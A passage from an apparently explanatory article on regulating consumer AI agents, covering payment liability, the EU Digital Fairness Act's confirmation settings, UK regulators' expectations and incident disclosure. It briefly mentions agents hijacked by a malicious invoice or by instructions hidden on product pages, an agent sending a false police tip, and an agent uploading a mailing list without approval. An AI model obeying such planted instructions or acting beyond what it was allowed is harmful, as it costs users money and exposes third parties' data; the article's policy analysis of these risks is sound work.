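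Liability is less clear if a fraudster hijacks the agent with a malicious invoice. The bank could say that the customer gave the agent access to the account, and the customer could say that a thief made the payment. Even if the agent's log showed what happened, they could still disagree about who should pay.

Making the customer bear every loss is a poor general rule because it gives banks little reason to offer payment permissions with narrow limits. It would be fairer if the customer bore the loss from a payment they clearly allowed, and the bank bore it when it accepted a payment above a limit it could see. The agent's developer should pay if a defect in its product caused the mistake. A customer who disconnects an agent should also tell the bank, because under Regulation E that notice can change who pays.

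### The EU's proposal for shopping agents

Several governments are working on rules for agents, but few of them are binding yet. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Measure | Legal status | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal, not law | Consumers choose when a shopping agent must ask |
| UK regulators' letter of 16 November | Statement of expectations under existing law | Firms contact regulators early and reassess an agent when it changes |
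| Meta's changes for Muse in the UK | Amended consumer terms, and voluntary monitoring | Continued review by two regulators |
| ICO guidance on agents | Due in spring 2027 | How data protection law applies to agents |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demand | Public statement by an official | Companies disclose incidents immediately |

The European Commission published the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had taken a position when EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) appeared the next day. If they agree on a text, the rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026).

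William Fry, an Irish law firm, considers Article 26 the most important part for AI businesses. It covers traders that offer consumers software able to make contracts for them. When consumers first use such an agent, they would have to choose one of three settings:

- The agent asks before every contract.
- It asks only before certain contracts, using criteria the consumer sets, such as a maximum price.
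- It never asks.

The consumer could change the setting at any time. Even under the third setting, the agent would have to disclose a conflict of interest and ask for confirmation if its provider receives a payment for proposing the contract. For example, an agent that the consumer pays for by subscription could reorder printer paper without asking, but an agent whose provider earns a commission from the paper shop would have to disclose the conflict and ask first.

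This is a sensible way to make paid recommendations visible, and it gives developers a reason to avoid commissions. But an agent that earns commission on most purchases would ask for confirmation so often that many people would probably approve without reading, as they do with Claude Code's permission prompts. William Fry also notes that a shop has an interest in selling its own products, so the rule might prevent its assistant from ever buying without confirmation.

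Article 26 mostly protects the consumer who uses the agent. It wouldn't settle a dispute like Amazon's, because nothing in the proposal requires shops to admit agents. It also leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law, so 27 legal systems would determine who pays when an agent misreads an instruction. The article doesn't cover financial services.

Shops might also try to manipulate the agent, for instance by hiding instructions on a product page. The proposal bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers, but William Fry says it doesn't address those that manipulate their agents. The general rules may help, but only if an agent's decision counts as the consumer's. The Parliament and Council could easily fix this by extending the ban to interfaces that manipulate agents.

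*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved, and lists this among the questions to examine in the coming weeks.

### What UK regulators expect

The UK's competition, financial services, privacy and communications regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. According to Legal 500's summary of their 16 November joint letter to ministers, they expect companies that launch personal agents to contact regulators early, meet the legal requirements before launch, and check those requirements again whenever the product changes. For example, an agent that explains a household's spending might later start recommending loans, and its provider could then need authorisation as a credit broker.

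The letter creates no new offence, but existing law applies. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) quotes a separate joint statement in which the regulators say that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". They also want businesses to consider who is responsible if something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right. This partly settles who answers for a shop's own agent, but it helps less when a customer's agent and a shop's agent misunderstand each other, because two organisations have then deployed agents.

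Consumers already seem cautious. In a survey that Lewis Silkin cites, 66% trusted AI to compare prices, but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

Muse has been an early test of this approach. On 24 November, the competition regulator confirmed that Meta had amended its consumer terms after discussions, and the ICO confirmed that Meta had agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting. Legal 500 doesn't specify which terms changed, so it is hard to judge how much users gained. A voluntary arrangement is quick to set up, but Meta's competitors don't have to follow it.

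In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) says that an agent may gain access to a third party's personal information as well as its user's, for instance by opening the user's contacts to send out invitations. The people on that list can't change the agent's settings. Malcolm expects companies to reduce risks to "users and the wider public", but his advice to individuals is mostly about what users can do. The ICO's call for evidence closed in November, and the ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027. It would be useful for that guidance to include a simple way for third parties to find out what an agent holds about them and have it deleted.

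### Telling people after an incident

The FTC made its demand for immediate disclosure in a post on X by its director of public affairs, Joe Gabriel Simonson, after the news of the false police tip in October. He added that companies must act to remedy any harm and that this was "not optional", The Indian Express reports. He also mentioned the Super Intelligence Force, a US government task force, which Anthropic had informed that Friday.

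The social media post isn't a regulation, and the passages that The Indian Express quotes from it don't define an incident, name a law that requires disclosure, or specify who must be told. A developer couldn't tell from them whether it has to report, for example, every form an agent submits by mistake. The FTC may be able to act against a company that hides serious harm, but a clear duty to disclose would need a definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting it.

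It would also need to distinguish between affected parties and the public. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified all the government agencies involved, but didn't publicly name the agencies. That can be reasonable for a short time, because naming an agency before it has fixed a flaw could attract attackers. The affected agency needs the details immediately, including what the agent sent, when, and from which address. The public can usually wait for a fuller account if someone sets a date for it.

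Many organisations already have such a duty for personal data. In the UK and the EU, an organisation generally has to report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay. These rules still apply when an AI agent causes the breach. If the research group were in the UK and found in week 2 that its agent had given away the mailing list, it would have to assess the risk at once, and couldn't wait until week 10 just because nobody had approved the upload.

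Even if the law didn't require it, the group should write to the people on the list. The message should say which data the agent shared, which company received it, and whether that company has deleted it. It should also say that an AI agent uploaded the data, and give Maria's address for questions, not the agent's.
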